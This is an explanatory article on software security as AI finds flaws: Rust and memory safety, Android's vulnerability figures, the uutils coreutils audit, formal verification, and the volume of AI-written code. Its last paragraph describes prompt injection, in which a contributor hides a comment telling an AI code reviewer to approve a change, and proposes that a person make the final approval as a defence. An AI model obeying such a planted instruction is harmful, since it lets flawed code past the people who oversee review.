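ISRG guesses that projects with the means and motivation could remove "maybe" 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. To measure how AI review affects the number of new flaws, researchers could use the same tools to search code that a team wrote before and after adopting it, then compare the flaws per thousand lines.

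Some of the most effective automatic checks need no AI. Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* describes an old web application that was open to SQL injection almost everywhere. In this attack, a visitor types text into a form, the program pastes it into a database command, and the database carries out part of the text as an instruction. The team wrote one function that keeps visitors' text separate from commands and changed every database query to use it. They then added a rule that automatically rejected any code change that accessed the database another way.

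This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from coming back. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues that similar measures could address six of the ten most common causes of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, including the top three. He admits that such a change is painful for a team already behind on repairs, because the team has to fall a little further behind while making it.

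### Which developers will run the checks

Anscombe assumes that any team would check its code, but ISRG expects that the vast majority of projects without the means or motivation for thorough AI audits will be extremely vulnerable. Some projects can't afford the models or don't have time to deal with the results. Others can check their own code but not the components they build on. Some maintainers don't put security first, and some distrust AI.

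The scan itself is often the smallest part of the cost, as in Contrast Security's example, because engineers have to review the findings. Checking each change as programmers write it should produce fewer findings at once, and the person who made the change still remembers how it works. But somebody has to review the findings for every change, and a volunteer who maintains a library may have nobody to share that work with.

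Incentives to check software for flaws are also weak. A maker pays for the checks and accepts the delay, but its customers suffer much of the damage if it skips them. When a library is free, each company that depends on it can hope that another will pay for the checks. IFP, a US think tank, argues that market forces alone won't fix this, because critical libraries have very few resources for security.

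ISRG mentions programmes that help projects get access to AI models. It also expects attackers to supply some of the missing motivation, because criminals will exploit neglected software so often that users will notice and abandon it sooner than in the past. That may work for programs that people choose and can easily replace, but it is less likely to work for components that sit inside other programs and that most users have never heard of.

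Repairs also take longer when components are nested inside other components. Sergei G points out that a fix three levels down helps nobody until the maker of each component in between has released a new version and the final program has adopted it. A team can therefore check all its own code and still release software that contains a flaw from someone else's component.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

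Weston, who argued that serious flaws are no longer rare, wants developers to prevent whole classes of flaw instead of finding flaws one at a time. His main example is memory-safe languages such as Rust.

The photo viewer's missing length check is a typical memory error. Its programmer wrote the viewer in C, an older language that leaves such checks to her. In Rust, the same careless line might read:

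`caption[..length].copy_from_slice(&file_data[..length]);`

The programmer has again forgotten to check the length, but a Rust program keeps track of the size of each block of memory. If the file gives a length of 5,000 and the block holds only 64 characters, the program detects the mismatch and stops. An attacker can still use such a photograph to crash the viewer, but not to take it over.

Rust also prevents a subtler error. The viewer might close a photograph and release its memory while the slideshow still holds the address. If the viewer then stores something else there, perhaps data that an attacker chose, the slideshow reads it as the old photograph. A C compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, usually accepts code with this error. The Rust compiler works out how long each block of memory will exist and rejects any program that could use a block after it has been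 released.

Memory errors can leak data as well as let attackers take control. Ubuntu's *USN-8697-1* warns of one in the C version of `uniq`, a tool that filters out repeated lines of text. Carefully chosen text could make the tool read past the end of its memory, which might crash it or reveal sensitive information. According to *Solving the Memory Safety Problem, Once and for All* (Wallach, 2026), Microsoft, Google and others trace 60% to 70% of their vulnerabilities to memory errors.

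This protection is incomplete because some tasks, such as controlling hardware directly, require operations that Rust's compiler cannot check. Programmers have to put these operations in blocks labelled "unsafe". *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI system found memory errors in Rust's own core libraries, which other Rust programs build on. Code with no unsafe blocks of its own could trigger some of these errors.

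### Google's results with Android

Weston supports his case with figures from Google that cover only the Android operating system. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). The share fell below 20% in 2025, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

The share of memory errors can fall simply because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory vulnerabilities for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that Android's total vulnerabilities fell from about 290 to 150, while flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to 115. This rough calculation suggests a large improvement that came entirely from fewer memory errors. Google adds that memory errors tend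 to be more severe than other flaws and that attackers are more likely to exploit them, so the danger probably fell by more than the total number of flaws did.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of Android. From about 2019 its developers wrote more and more of their new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. They reasoned that people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so that the share remaining after *t* years is

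*e^(−t/L)*

where *L* is the average lifetime of a flaw. With the 2.5 years that Google assumed in a simulation, about 14% of the flaws remain after five years. Once developers stop adding memory errors, the number should therefore fall quickly even if nobody touches the old code.

AI searches weaken this reasoning. Researchers can calculate lifetimes only from flaws that somebody has found, so old code may have looked safe partly because few people were examining it. Flaws in curl have lasted much longer than 2.5 years, with a median age of about seven years. On the same curve, that corresponds to an average lifetime of about ten years, and around 60% of the flaws would remain after five. Android's figures also end in 2025, before AI searches became so productive.

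Reports about the new code differ slightly. SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026) says that Google reported no new memory errors in five million lines. Vander Stoep describes one error, in a component called CrabbyAVIF, that Google's developers fixed before release. From that one error, he estimates 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++.

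An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had much less time to search the Rust code. But the gap is so large that even if an AI search found ten more such flaws, the Rust code would still have about 450 times fewer per line.

Rust also seems to save Google time. Google's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing a change written in Rust than one in C++, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers withdraw changes because of many kinds of mistakes, so Rust may prevent more than memory errors. These savings may persuade more companies to adopt Rust than security does, since the company that writes the software benefits directly.

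### Flaws that survive a rewrite

The day after Weston's keynote, Shoshitaishvili described attempts to rewrite critical C and C++ libraries in Rust. Forrester reports that he concluded the bugs did not disappear, but it does not name the libraries or the kinds of flaw.

A separate and much better documented case involves Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux. Canonical decided to replace the GNU coreutils, basic tools for tasks such as copying and deleting files. The originals are written in C, and the replacements, called uutils, are written in Rust. Canonical hired the security firm Zellic to examine the replacements between December 2025 and March 2026. According to Canonical's *An update on rust-coreutils* (2026), Zellic found 113 problems, most of which the developers have since fixed. The problems led to 44 CVEs. According to figures that Alan Coopersmith of Oracle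 passed on to a public mailing list, the auditors rated 7 of the first 73 problems critical and 11 high.

corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* (2026), an article from a Rust consultancy, explains many of the flaws. The table describes four of them.

| Tool | What it does | Mistake in the Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| `install` | Copies a file into place | It deleted the old file and then created a new one under the same name. In between, an attacker could put a link there that redirected the copy to another file, such as the one that stores passwords |
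| `chmod` | Changes who may use a file | A safeguard refused to alter the whole system if the user typed `/`, but accepted `/../`, which means the same |
| `kill` | Stops running programs | It took `-1` to mean every program the user could see, where the original reads it as the number of a signal |
| `sort` | Sorts lines of text | It crashed if a file name in a list contained unusual bytes |

None of the 44 CVEs was a memory error. The Rust compiler checks how a program uses memory, but it cannot check whether the program does what the programmer intended. Both `/` and `/../` are valid text, and only a person who knows how folders work would see that the safeguard should treat them alike. Similarly, a Rust version of the photo-sharing website can use memory correctly and still show one customer another's private album because it doesn't check who owns the album.

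The rewrite also introduced mistakes that the original did not have. GNU's developers have had about 40 years to discover the unusual situations in which their tools fail, and anyone who starts again has to rediscover them. Rust may have made the `install` mistake easier to make, because its most convenient functions look up a file by name each time, while C programmers tend to keep using a file they have already opened. Funk (2026) recounts in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that Ubuntu 26.04 kept the C versions of the tools for copying, moving and deleting files because of similar timing flaws in the Rust versions.

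But corrode lists nine memory errors in the C originals, taken from GNU's release notes between 2021 and 2026, while Zellic found none in the Rust versions. The audit could have missed some, but the difference fits the pattern in Android.

Weston and Shoshitaishvili can therefore both be right. Google used Rust mainly for new code, which had no accumulated fixes to lose. Rewriting a mature program in Rust removes one class of flaw but may add others, at least for a while. The uutils developers now run GNU's tests against their tools, which should catch many of the differences.

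Sergei G found a wider range of remaining flaws when he searched Rust projects. He confirmed 63 problems by demonstrating each one, and developers had resolved 33 by early August. They included crashes, inputs that make a program run extremely slowly, logic errors and a few mistakes that reached unsafe code. He found two in Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome, and six in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He doesn't say how much code he searched, so his count cannot show whether Rust programs have fewer flaws overall.

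The benefit of Rust also depends on the kind of software. By its maker's count, most of the flaws NOVA found in open-source projects were problems of logic or meaning, and switching to Rust would leave most of those in place. Rust would help much more in operating systems and browsers, where memory errors have been the largest group of flaws.

AI may speed up rewriting. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* reports that the company used it to help translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust. IFP says that people now take longer to review such translations than AI takes to produce them. The experience with uutils is a reason for reviewers not to hurry. In his April slides, *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) suggests that the whole move to memory safety might take until 2060, or until 2035 if AI makes software work 10 to 100 times faster, but he puts a question mark after both dates.

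### Mathematical proof and smaller targets

Because memory-safe languages leave logic errors in place, Weston also recommends **formal verification**, a mathematical proof that a program lacks a given kind of error. A test tries particular inputs, while a proof covers all of them. For the photo viewer, the statement to prove might be:

*for every photo file, the number of characters copied ≤ the space set aside*

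The careless repair that set aside space for 8,000 characters passes the researcher's test, but the proof would fail because the statement is false for a caption of 8,001 characters.

Weston told SiliconANGLE that AI agents had greatly increased the amount of this work Microsoft could do. The agents helped Microsoft find a flaw that had passed every test and a review by human experts, and that would have been close to catastrophic if released. This is the clearest example here of a pre-release check stopping a serious flaw, though Weston did not identify the product.

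A proof covers only what someone thought to state. To prove that the photo-sharing website protects private albums, someone must first write down who may open an album, and a mistake in that rule would make the proof worthless. Proofs also take a lot of work. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project, open to anyone since November 2024, to prove that Rust's standard library is free of the kind of error that Microsoft's AI found there. The library has about 34,000 functions and a new version every six weeks. Four proof tools now run automatically as part of its tests, so that a later change doesn't break an earlier proof unnoticed. Weston advises companies to start with their most critical security boundaries, which is sensible given the effort.

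His other proposal is to reduce the amount of software in use. IANS reports that he said in the keynote that this leaves less for attackers to reach. If the photo viewer supports thirty image formats and its users need five, the maker can delete the code for the other twenty-five, along with any flaws in it. This is more affordable for a small maker than formal verification, although there is usually a customer who needs the deleted feature.

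### AI-written code and the growth in software

AI now writes much of the new software as well as checking it. Cable (2026), in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, warns that AI is expanding software production and the discovery of flaws at the same time. The number of new flaws that reach users is roughly

*amount of new code × flaws per line × share of flaws that checks miss*

In the earlier example, a team's new code added 60 flaws a year. Suppose AI triples the amount of code the team writes, with as many flaws per line as before. Without better checks, the team would release 180 flaws a year. Checks that catch two-thirds of them would bring the number back to 60, and checks that catch 90% would reduce it to 18. Checks that catch only 20% would leave 144, more than twice as many as before the team used AI. Each program might be safer than its predecessor while the total number of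 flaws across all software goes up.

The quality of AI-written code therefore matters as much as the quality of the checks. In his April essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier writes that software made on demand by AI is generally full of vulnerabilities. He blames the models, which learned from a lot of insecure code, and users who don't understand security but have an AI write programs for them. He expects the models to improve but gives no measured rates.

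In 1Password's test, about 4.5% of the AI-written patches added a new flaw, but a patch is a small change to an existing program, so that rate is not a reliable estimate for whole applications. The test also had no human baseline. A fair comparison would give programmers and several generations of models the same tasks and search all the results for flaws in the same way.

The choice of programming language may also help. ISRG argues that AI models work better in languages with strict rules, such as Rust. A likely reason is that the compiler rejects many wrong attempts, so the model can correct them before anyone runs the program.

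### Schneier's case for the long run

Schneier is more hopeful about the future. He uses "instant software" to mean programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation, and that the user may delete soon afterwards. An attacker usually cannot get a copy to study, and an exploit for one program won't work on millions of others. Attackers also have little time to exploit a program that exists for an afternoon. These advantages shrink if people keep the programs for years, as he expects many will, or share them in public collections.

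He also imagines AI that finds and repairs flaws as a normal part of writing software. The finished software could then have no vulnerabilities that are easy to find, though it might still have others. Tools that find flaws can also help train models to write secure code, so better discovery could lead to fewer new mistakes. Eventually, AI agents might scan an organisation's network continuously and repair what they find, without waiting for the software's maker. Licence agreements would have to change first, because makers currently control when their products receive patches.

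Schneier calls this an optimistic view and lists five unknowns on which it depends:

1. How well AI finds flaws in commercial programs without seeing their source code. He thinks it will soon do this well.
2. How much better AI will get at writing secure code.
3. How quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers can install them.
4. How plentiful flaws are and how easy they are to find, whether AI will find the subtle ones, and how well attackers coordinate.
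5. Whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on.

The second matters most for new software. Progress there would help users of new programs even if organisations kept patching slowly, because those programs would have fewer flaws to patch. It would not help old equipment, and Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders cannot reliably repair it.

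The fifth affects the checks themselves. Someone who contributes code could hide an instruction in a comment for the AI reviewer to approve the change. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI model processes. Schneier doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. A project that accepts outside contributions would therefore be safer if its AI reviewer could only raise objections, and a person or a fixed rule had to give the final approval.
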